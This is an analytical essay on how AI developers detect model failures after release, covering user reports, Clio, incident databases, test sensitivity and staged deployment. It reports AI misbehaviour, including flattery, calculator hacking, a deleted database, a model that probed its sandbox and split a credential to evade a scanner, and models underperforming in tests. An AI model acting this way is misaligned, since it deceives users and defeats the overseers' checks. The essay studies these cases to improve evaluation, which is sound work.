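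Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, and some misbehaviour is hard to recognise without it. For example, a reply that confidently states a doubtful figure looks the same whether or not the model doubted it. When the grader could not see the reasoning, forecasts for concealed uncertainty were about three times worse, but the average for all misbehaviour of this type was only slightly worse.

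Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. They collected each model's replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 check them for misbehaviour. Anthropic researchers had already ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that invents long conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, which is surprising because one method uses ordinary requests and the other uses extreme situations. The agreement could mean that everyday failures predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll think it could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures, which would make it a weaker test of serious ones than it seems. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

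The evidence that WildChat works comes from OpenAI's comparison with its own private data. Other companies have not published such a comparison. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT models, so it may be a worse guide to how people use Claude or Gemini.

### Failures too rare to appear

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Even if it appears once, the audit may miss it. Williams and colleagues assume the audit will always notice a failure that appears ten times. To expect ten cases, OpenAI would have to replay 100 million conversations.

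They suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they occur in real traffic and then correcting for this, as in importance sampling. If all the failures came from 1% of conversations, a million replays drawn only from those would be as informative as 100 million drawn at random. Dividing the failure rate by 100 would then give the rate for all traffic. OpenAI is already working on ways to choose such conversations. Its *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety tests.

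This works only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky. If the failure also occurs in the other 99%, the corrected figure will be too low. Replaying old conversations also cannot reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because none of them used it.

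## Who notices each kind of failure first

Users were the first to notice ten of the sixteen cases in the table below. The last column gives the time from the day the developer made a change, or finished releasing it, to the day the developer began to reverse or repair it. "Unknown" means the published accounts don't make this clear.

| Case | Kind of failure | Tests before release | Who noticed first | Time until remedy |
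|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | Pattern across users | Good scores, and A/B users liked it | Expert testers, then users | 3 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins (2025–26) | Pattern across users | No test counted them | Users and a safety researcher | About 4 months |
| Claude confirming false beliefs (2025) | Pattern across users | Unknown | Researchers analysing conversations | Unknown |
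| Bing Chat's long sessions (2023) | Drift | Mostly short conversations | Users | Days after the press reports |
| ChatGPT's weakening safeguards (2025) | Drift | Unknown | Unknown | Over 8 months, in stages |
| Claude's three server faults (2025) | Product | Benchmarks found nothing | Mostly users | 30, 8 and 10 days |
| Claude Code's lower effort (2026) | Product | A slight loss, which Anthropic accepted | Users | 34 days |
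| Claude Code's lost reasoning (2026) | Product | Passed every check | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit (2026) | Product | No loss | Anthropic's wider evaluations | 4 days |
| Grok's extremist posts (July 2025) | Product | Unknown | Users | 16 hours |
| Gemini's images of people (2024) | Product | Unknown | Users | 3 weeks |
| Calculator hacking (2025) | Product, tools | No test looked for it | Apparently OpenAI | Still present 4 months later |
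| Replit's deleted database (2025) | Product, tools | Unknown | The user | Unknown |
| OpenAI's long-task model (2026) | Product, tools | Tests missed it | OpenAI, from staff use | Unknown |
| Google's AI Overviews (2024) | Rare output | Passed red teams and a live trial | Users | Within weeks |
| Gemini's message to a student (2024) | Rare output | Unknown | The user | Unknown |

The times depend somewhat on which start and end dates are used. The GPT-4o rollback ended about five days after the rollout began. The 30 days for the server fault end on 4 September 2025, when Anthropic deployed the repair, but the repair reached Amazon's platform only on 18 September, 44 days after the fault began. The four months for the goblins end when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, although GPT-5.5 still had the habit.

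How quickly a developer fixes a failure depends at least as much on whether it has something to go back to as on how quickly somebody notices. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o, and Anthropic could delete one line from a prompt. For failures in long conversations, OpenAI had to train a better model because no earlier one was reliably safe. Even when reports come quickly, a fix can take a long time, as it did with Claude Code's effort setting.

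Most of the evidence for the sixteen cases comes from accounts that the developers chose to publish. A company has a strong reason to publish when users have already complained in public, and less reason to describe a fault that its own staff found and quietly repaired, so the table probably overstates the share of failures that users noticed first. The table also omits failures that nobody has noticed, so the typical delay before someone notices a failure is probably longer than the table suggests.

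No published study appears to have systematically counted who noticed such failures first. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest. It matched 1,901 incidents from public databases with the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). But companies write these filings for investors. A company may have noticed a fault first, repaired it and told its customers without mentioning it in a filing, so the 1.7% is weak evidence of who noticed first.

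*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorted 36 documented incidents by how easily someone could have detected them, and classed 19 (53%) as silent. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, and this sample favoured incidents with documented harm. None of the infrastructure failures was silent, which the study attributes to their setting off ordinary error alarms. Claude's server faults don't fit that pattern. The servers returned replies that were worse but looked normal to a computer, so users had to report the problem.

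### What users notice and what they miss

Regular users are quick to notice lost quality and changes of tone because they can compare today's replies with last month's. A programmer who gives Claude similar work every day is in effect testing it on her own projects, in the public version and with her own settings, which is often closer to real use than any test the developer runs. Users also notice striking outputs, such as a chatbot telling a student to die, because these are clearly wrong without any comparison.

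Users are worse at identifying the exact fault. They correctly complained about GPT-5.1's tone, but it was a safety researcher who suggested counting how often the model used the word "goblin".

The number of reports a fault produces is roughly the number of times it occurs, multiplied by the chance that the user notices it and the chance that a user who notices will report it. Suppose two faults each occur 10,000 times a day. One puts a Thai word into an English reply, which 90% of users notice. If 2% of those report it, the developer gets 180 reports a day. The other is calculator hacking, which perhaps one user in 1,000 notices. If 2% of those report it too, the developer gets one report every five days.

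Few people read the record of a model's tool use, where calculator hacking shows up, and each mention of a goblin looked fine on its own. In other cases users see the behaviour and like it, as with GPT-4o's flattery and the Claude conversations that led people to adopt distorted beliefs. In early results from an Oxford study, summarised by Anthropic (2026), users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model that disagreed less would receive fewer complaints, whether or not it should have disagreed.

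The person harmed may be the least likely to report the failure. Allan Brooks had no reason to complain while he still believed in his mathematical discovery. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 reported incidents involving children and found no child's own account among them. It also notes that harms that build up slowly, such as dependency and subtle persuasion, rarely produce a single event to report. Adults may report a disaster on a child's behalf, but they are less likely to notice that a 12-year-old has gradually stopped asking her friends for advice.

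People who post about AI failures are an unusual subset of those who notice them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports from the social network X of AI systems apparently scheming against their users, notes that users must know enough to recognise the behaviour and find it dramatic enough to post. It adds that confidentiality rules often prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Business use is therefore likely to be underrepresented, even though an agent with access to a company's systems can do far more damage than a chatbot.

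### Why reports are hard to read

People complain every day about models that have not changed. Anthropic could not at first tell the reports of August 2025 from this normal variation, and it had the same difficulty with reports about Claude Code in March 2026. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints on an average day, and that the number commonly varies by 100 either way. The first server fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If the people affected complained five times as often as usual, the total would rise to about 1,032, which is too small a change to stand out from the normal variation. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the rate would have reached 1,640 complaints a day.

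Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of a load-balancing change. Anthropic did not immediately connect the two, because the change was routine and the company had no clear way to link complaints to its recent changes.

Such a link would make a weak signal much stronger. In the same example, if each complaint included the type of server that produced the reply, engineers could count only complaints about replies from the wrong servers. They would expect about eight a day and find about 40, so the fault would be obvious within a day or two. Recording the product version and settings would help in the same way with faults like those in Claude Code.

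Faults that reach only some users also produce contradictory reports. During the server faults, one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague had none. Both reports would be accurate, but an engineer who read them together might conclude that the first programmer had been unlucky or had asked a harder question. Overlapping changes, like those in Claude Code, add to the confusion.

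Staff could settle some of these arguments by looking for the fault themselves, but this was harder at Anthropic. Staff used a different version of Claude Code than users did, and privacy rules limited their reading of users' conversations. Those rules protect people who tell Claude about their illnesses and marriages, but they also make faults slower to find. The conversations engineers can read most easily are the ones annoyed users send in, which offer little help with failures that users like.

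### Feedback buttons

The simplest way for users to report a failure is through a button or command in the product. Claude's apps have a thumbs-down button, and Claude Code has had the commands /bug and /feedback. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the 2026 faults because of people who used /feedback or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Anthropic had reason to be generous because it was apologising to its customers, but the claim fits the rest of its account, in which neither its evaluations nor its staff reproduced the problems at first.

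A user's report is most useful when it includes the conversation, date, version and settings, because an engineer can then run the conversation again. A thumbs-down shows only that something displeased someone.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are weak evidence that a model isn't flattering users, and weaker still if the developer trains on the ratings, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will probably get more of them whether or not its answers have improved, so the developer needs another way to check whether the answers are better.

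### Analysing conversations without reading them

A developer can also look for problems that nobody has reported. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study millions of conversations without having staff read them. A model notes attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The system groups conversations whose notes have similar meanings, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Before analysts see the results, the system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information.

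Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations change subject more often than invented ones, so Clio may be less accurate in use. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is not much of an obstacle.

The method can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, the team compared the share the classifiers had flagged with a separate model's rating of how worrying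 the group was. The classifiers had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs.

Those successes concern misuse by customers. To find a fault in the model itself, an analyst has to ask the right question. If she groups conversations by subject, flattering and candid replies about business plans will be in the same group. To find the flattery, she has to ask how the model replies, which means she already suspects something. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs and found a pattern that users had not reported.

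Clio is also poor at finding rare failures, because it looks for patterns shared by many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and allows a few authorised staff to trace results back to accounts, but a single message like the one Gemini sent to the student would still be easy to miss. Published Clio results have also left out business customers.

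In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the testing organisation METR, design their own studies with the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a sample that size would contain about 190 cases of severe distortion of a user's beliefs, enough to study if the research question picked them out.

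Claude answers the researcher's question for every conversation, and a badly worded question puts conversations in misleading categories. For example, if the question asked whether Claude agreed with the user, a correct "yes, that's the right dose" would be counted as flattery. Nobody can read the underlying conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's staff normally revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups in the pilot could not, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. The groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic limited its right to review the findings to matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy, which makes the studies considerably more independent than its own. However, it still chose the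 partners and paid for the analysis.

Wider access also depends on the privacy protections, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that these can leak sensitive information.

Developers watch their own staff and training runs more closely than they watch the public, but this monitoring has gaps too. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the runs behind two incidents the company reported. If monitors check samples at random, they have an 80% chance of missing a misbehaviour that occurs in one sample and an 11% chance of missing one that occurs in ten. Anthropic's first scan for a set of four incidents missed one of them.

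### Incident databases

Public databases collect the cases that reach the news. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC, a register of AI incidents and controversies. The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation's reports of accidents and near misses, which have helped make flying safer. But pilots and airlines can report what they see from inside the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC rely mainly on news and trade media. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so its contents partly reflect what those seven notice.

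These databases would be good at recording Grok's posts or the Replit deletion, which have a date, a victim and a headline, but bad at recording a slow rise in flattery. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that harm is so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The databases are therefore useful for showing that a type of harm happens, but a rising count is much harder to interpret because it could reflect more failures, more users or more journalists writing about AI.

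Developers have the fuller evidence in their records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they can collect detailed data about their systems but have poor incentives to share what they find. According to *Deviant Machines*, California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU requires providers of the general-purpose models it considers most risky to report serious incidents without undue delay. These rules cover severe events, so an update that made a chatbot too agreeable would probably not qualify, even if it affected hundreds of millions of people.

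### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can produce better evidence than most users because they know what a developer needs to reproduce a fault. Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code sessions and Steven Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcript are good examples, but both researchers already had the conversations and published their findings independently.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular channel for outsiders to report flaws, modeled on software security, where companies invite strangers to report weaknesses and sometimes pay them. It calls for a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce and rank flaws, and for companies to accept reports on a broad range of problems and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company that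 might have the same flaw. This matters because many products run on the same few models, and a company that builds an app on someone else's model may never hear about a fault that another customer found.

Such a channel should work well for striking outputs and for faults that a tester can trigger at will. It would work less well for flattery or drift, because one transcript rarely shows either and the tester needs hundreds. Researchers also often test through the API, which was working normally in spring 2026 while Claude Code was not. A researcher who repeated a Claude Code user's prompt through the API would have reported no fault, so the form needs to record the product, version and settings as well as the model name.

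## How much weight a finding made before release deserves

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public can report faults in it. By then the developer's tests will usually have found nothing serious, or it would still be working on the model. How reassuring that is depends on the tests' sensitivity, the probability that a test detects a failure that exists.

### What a clean result is worth

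Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance that a new model gives in too easily to users who repeat a false claim. It runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and the test finds nothing. If s is the test's sensitivity, the chance that the model has the fault anyway is

0.2(1 − s) / [0.2(1 − s) + 0.8]

If 200 of 1,000 models have a fault and every model without it passes the test, a test with 90% sensitivity passes 820 models, 20 of them faulty. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of having the fault. A test with 10% sensitivity passes 980 models, 180 of them faulty, so the chance is about 18%. Either developer could truthfully report that its model had passed, but the one with the worse test has learned almost nothing, because the chance of a fault was already 20% before the test.

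Sensitivity depends on the failure as well as the test. A test of 1,000 random prompts is almost certain to catch a failure that affects one reply in 100, but has only about a 10% chance of catching one that affects one in 10,000.

### How sensitive current tests are

No developer appears to have published the sensitivity of its release tests, so outsiders have to judge it from past cases.

Tests probably catch nearer 90% of the changes that show only across many users when the change is large and the developer already measures the behaviour. OpenAI's deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases. For a habit nobody has thought to count, such as mentioning goblins, 10% is a better guess. The audit by Williams and colleagues would have caught calculator hacking, but this is limited evidence, because an audit that catches only 5% of problems would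 still succeed on a single attempt one time in 20.

Findings from tests for drift deserve a weight closer to 10%. Many of these tests stop after one reply, before drift can begin, and even OpenAI's long-conversation test of October 2025 missed a serious weakness.

Product faults vary more in how easily tests catch them. Broad evaluations can catch a bad instruction sent with every request, as Anthropic's eventually did, but they are unlikely to catch a fault that appears only in an unusual state, such as a session left idle for an hour. No test can catch a fault that the developer introduces after running it.

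The chance that testing before release catches a rare output depends on how rare the output is. A developer who already suspects a particular kind of prompt can sample it thousands of times and have a chance close to 90% of catching the failure. For a cruel reply in the middle of ordinary homework help, the chance is probably below 10%.

### Tests that share a blind spot

System cards often report dozens of tests, but their combined weight depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose three tests each have a sensitivity of 50%. If their misses are independent, only one fault in eight escapes all three, and three clean results reduce the 20% chance of a fault to about 3%. But if all three detect the same half of the faults, three clean results leave the chance at about 11%, the same as one clean result would, and ten more tests of the same kind would not reduce it further.

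Tests before release often miss failures that depend on language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched medical questions in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The questions covered malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. One asked whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months may stop treatment. Stopping then would be dangerous because the standard course lasts six months. Two Hausa speakers independently scored the 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

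Five of the models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware without an internet connection. Their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while a leading commercial model's score fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The small models, including two trained specially for medicine, could have passed any number of English tests.

The study is small, and the size of the harm is uncertain. In the first count, 38% of the small models' answers in Hausa and 5% in English were scored as harmful, but the two scorers disagreed about whether an unintelligible answer to an emergency counts as harmful. After the researchers settled on a rule, the Hausa figure was 25%. The gap between the small models and the large one is better established, because the second scorer also found it without having seen the first scorer's marks.

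Bengio and colleagues describe the general remedy as defence in depth: layering independent safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. They compare it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. The same reasoning applies to tests only if they differ in ways that affect which faults they catch. Two tests with different questions but the same language, conversation length and grading model may well miss the same faults.

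### What a warning shows

A clean result is weak evidence about situations that the test didn't include. A warning proves that the behaviour is possible, at least in the conditions of the test, but it often gives little indication of how common the behaviour will be.

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 73% of the cases in OpenAI's test of replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania. Such signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages, so even if all of those messages had been as difficult as the test cases, the model would have failed on about one message in 14,000. The true rate was probably lower, because OpenAI had chosen difficult cases. Readers need both rates to judge the problem, because the 73% alone makes failure look constant and the overall rate alone can make it look negligible. At 2.5 billion messages a day, one in 14,000 would be about 180,000 failures a day, all with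 people who may be seriously ill.

Warnings are most likely to overstate a problem when the scenario is contrived. Suppose testers tell a booking agent to get a refund by midnight, make the airline's office unreachable, and leave the agent a way to impersonate the customer. If the agent impersonates the customer in 40% of runs, that is worth knowing, but in ordinary work it could usually leave a message or ask the customer what to do. If one real task in 100,000 reaches a dead end like this, the agent would impersonate someone in about one task in 250,000. To turn the 40% into an overall rate, a developer has to estimate how often the situation arises.

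The number of scenarios the testers tried also matters. One alarming result from 500 different scenarios is much weaker evidence of a general tendency than one from the only scenario they ran. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave false information to complete a task, or behaved differently in training and in use. They warn that such results may not generalise to real use, but still treat them as evidence of a technical difficulty.

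### The evaluation gap

Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They give three reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, since a model can, for example, use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Even a sound benchmark may not predict behaviour with real users. And testers can't anticipate every way a model will fail. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got past models' refusals just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

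To support the point about real users, they cite two studies that are worth examining, because neither shows quite what they take from it.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing the content. They then asked the original and warm models up to 1,625 questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. Bengio and colleagues repeat the study's headline range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.

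The gap in errors between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when messages expressed sadness and 11 points when users stated a false belief. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. To check whether retraining itself was to blame, the researchers trained two models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so.

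The study found these errors in a laboratory, using questions that any developer could have asked before release. It is good evidence that the standard benchmarks had almost no sensitivity to this fault and that a better-aimed test detected it easily, which is a reason to write better tests. Bengio and colleagues conclude from the study that some harms surface only during deployment, but it is only weak evidence that tests cannot find such faults.

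The other study concerns an AI system that makes health-related calls, such as follow-ups with patients. According to Bengio and colleagues, it found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The study's own abstract has nearly the opposite emphasis. For *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluate about 307,000 calls over four versions of the system. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%, and the rate of errors that could cause severe harm fell to 0.00%. They conclude that extensive testing of a system's answers provides strong assurance. The abstract does not compare these results with benchmark scores or say that the callers were patients.

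The study's authors also had an interest in the result, since Hippocratic AI makes the system and developed the method, as its co-founder and chief medical officer explains in a company post (Bhimani, 2025). Even taken at face value, a rate of 0.00% doesn't rule out severe errors. If a quarter of the calls tested the last version and none had a severe error, the rule of three would still allow a severe error in up to about one in 25,000 calls.

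The evaluation gap is real, but the two studies are less direct evidence for it than cases in which a developer tested a product, released it and then had to withdraw or repair it, such as the April 2025 update and the faults in Claude Code.

### Where tests do better than public use

Public use is a poor way to find the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, because people rarely report a mistaken answer that they liked. A test with known right answers can find these errors whether or not users notice them. Users also have little reason to report harm to someone else, such as a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image.

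Tests are also better for finding dangerous capabilities. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer needs to find out before somebody makes one with its help. It matters less here that a test is contrived, because a model that can give correct instructions in a laboratory can probably give them elsewhere, and a malicious user will set up the contrived circumstances himself. But some of these tests would require testers to have the model help with dangerous work, and in experiments some models have done worse in tests than in other settings.

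In 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, several companies added safeguards before release without waiting for proof of the danger. They are usually less cautious about a chatbot's character. When OpenAI released its flattering update that April, it also had no test that could rule out sycophancy, but it treated the absence of a bad result as permission to go ahead. The difference makes sense if it reflects how bad the worst outcome could be, though a milder harm could still be large in total because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT.

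### The dispute over learning from deployment

OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in its July 2026 report on a model that could work alone for long periods. The company says test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so a developer should also release a model to a limited group, monitor it closely and be ready to pause or withdraw it. Each failure then becomes a new test that the model must pass before more people get access.

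The report includes examples that a test writer would have had trouble inventing. OpenAI told the model to post its results on a public programming challenge only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the challenge's instructions and spent about an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces where the scanner would not see it. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles, so people designing tests around those models had little reason to look for workarounds.

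This is good evidence that limited use finds failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing a system to the public in order to learn from it, because the people exposed were OpenAI's own staff, under monitoring, and the company that wanted the information bore most of the consequences.

The main objection is that users of a public release bear that harm without having agreed to it. Bengio and colleagues describe companies' incentives as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and a company that delays a launch for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies may do less to reduce risk than society would want.

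Releasing a model in stages reduces the harm to users but does not eliminate it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a new version harms the user in one of every 100,000. If one in ten of these users reports it and the developer needs 20 reports to recognise the problem, about 200 people are harmed before the developer recognises it. That takes about five hours if everyone has the new version and 20 days if only 1% of users do. If the developer then needs three days to find a remedy, another 3,000 people are harmed in a full release but only 30 in the staged one. Staging therefore prevents most of the harm, but not the harm to the first 200 people. A developer can reduce that number by searching conversations for the problem instead of waiting for reports.

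The example also shows how a staged release can go wrong, because a short trial with few users is another test with low sensitivity. If the stage lasted a week, the developer would have about seven reports when it had to decide whether to expand, and it might well dismiss them.

The objection is strongest for harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission to the programming challenge, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one from a competing model, Claude Opus 4.7. The submission spread a useful idea, and nobody was hurt. If the model had posted customers' medical records, closing the submission would not have contained them either. A company also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

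OpenAI's argument therefore holds up well for reversible failures that monitoring can detect, if the first users know what they are taking part in. It does not justify skipping a test that could have found the failure, and OpenAI itself calls tests before release essential. Monitoring offers little protection for failures involving weapons or leaked private data, because the first one may already do serious harm.

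### What published results say about how hard alignment is

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. People often judge how hard it is from system cards and developers' research, and it is easy to read too much into both. Passing many tests does not show that alignment is easy if a misaligned model would have passed them too. Alarming behaviour in a contrived scenario shows that alignment is hard only if the behaviour also appears under ordinary conditions or persists despite attempts to fix it.

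The most useful thing a developer could add to a clean result is evidence that its tests can detect faults. It could run today's tests on models with known faults, such as the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, or train faults into copies of a model and count how many the tests find. If the tests found nine out of ten, the developer could be 95% confident that they detect at least about 60% of faults of that kind. Planted faults are probably easier to find than ones the engineers never imagined, so this figure would still be optimistic.

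How a failure responds to attempted fixes is often better evidence of how hard the problem is than the fact that it occurred. The flattery of April 2025 came largely from a poorly chosen reward, and restoring an earlier version removed the worst of it, which suggests a mistake in training more than a deep obstacle. Drift looks harder to fix, because the remedies researchers have tried have only reduced it. The goblin habit was harmless, but its spread to GPT-5.5 is slightly worrying because it suggests that developers don't fully understand what their training teaches.

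Developers also publish only part of what they know. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers don't disclose much about the safety problems that arose during development or how the models did in internal tests. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. An outsider should therefore give somewhat more weight to a failure that a company reports about its own product than to a success, since the company had more reason to leave the failure out. But the number of failures a developer publishes partly depends on its candour, and a developer that publishes twenty may be looking harder than one that publishes two.

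### Using these findings to decide on a release

A release decision depends on both the chance that a fault remains after testing and how much harm the fault would do compared with the loss from waiting. Suppose another month of work would certainly find and fix the fault. If a clean test leaves a 2% chance that the fault exists, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than about 50 times the loss from a month's delay. If the chance is 18%, the harm needs to be only about six times the loss. So a developer with weak tests should be much more willing to delay than one with strong tests, even if neither has found a fault.

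The same method applies to a tester's unease. Suppose 20% of models have a real fault of character, and experienced testers object to 60% of those and 20% of the rest. An objection then raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 43%. In April 2025 OpenAI set aside such an objection because of good A/B results. But users tend to like flattery, so a flattering model is at least as likely as a candid one to do well in an A/B test. The good results should therefore have left the 43% about the same or raised it.

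An objection from testers should pause a launch until somebody has measured what they noticed, but it should not automatically cancel the launch. With these numbers, testers would object to 28 of every 100 models, and 16 of those 28 objections would be sound. If a targeted test with 90% sensitivity then finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 7%, and the developer can go ahead with a better reason than the model's popularity with users.

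Being able to roll back makes a release less risky, but only if the earlier version was better on the problem in question and withdrawing the new one stops the harm. A rollback can also disrupt businesses that have built products on the new version. A developer should decide before release what would trigger a rollback, because the pressure to explain away a bad sign will be greater once customers depend on the model.

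Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur and later report how accurate the forecasts were. For now, though, a forecast needs a wide margin. If a developer can tolerate a behaviour in one reply in 50,000 and forecasts one in 100,000, that may seem safe. But a forecasting error as large as the worst one for GPT-5.4 would make the true rate about one in 5,000. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's own count after release, unless an auditor could check it.

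### Legal duties after release

Bengio and colleagues, whose report covers evidence published before December 2025, describe a few laws that apply to developers once a model is in use. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 advises companies on how to meet them, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk assessment and reduction, information security and reporting of serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report incidents and be transparent about their safety frameworks. A South Korean law sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.

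A duty to report incidents makes a developer disclose some of what it finds, but gives it less reason to go looking. None of these laws, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, specifies how closely a developer must watch a model after release, or requires it to measure how often ordinary misbehaviour occurs. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks have much the same gap. Most of those that Bengio and colleagues reviewed concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, so a rise in flattery or drift would not normally trigger any of their safeguards. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases the model.

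Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how the new laws will affect risk. Monitoring after release for the failures most common in ordinary use therefore still depends largely on what each company has promised to do.
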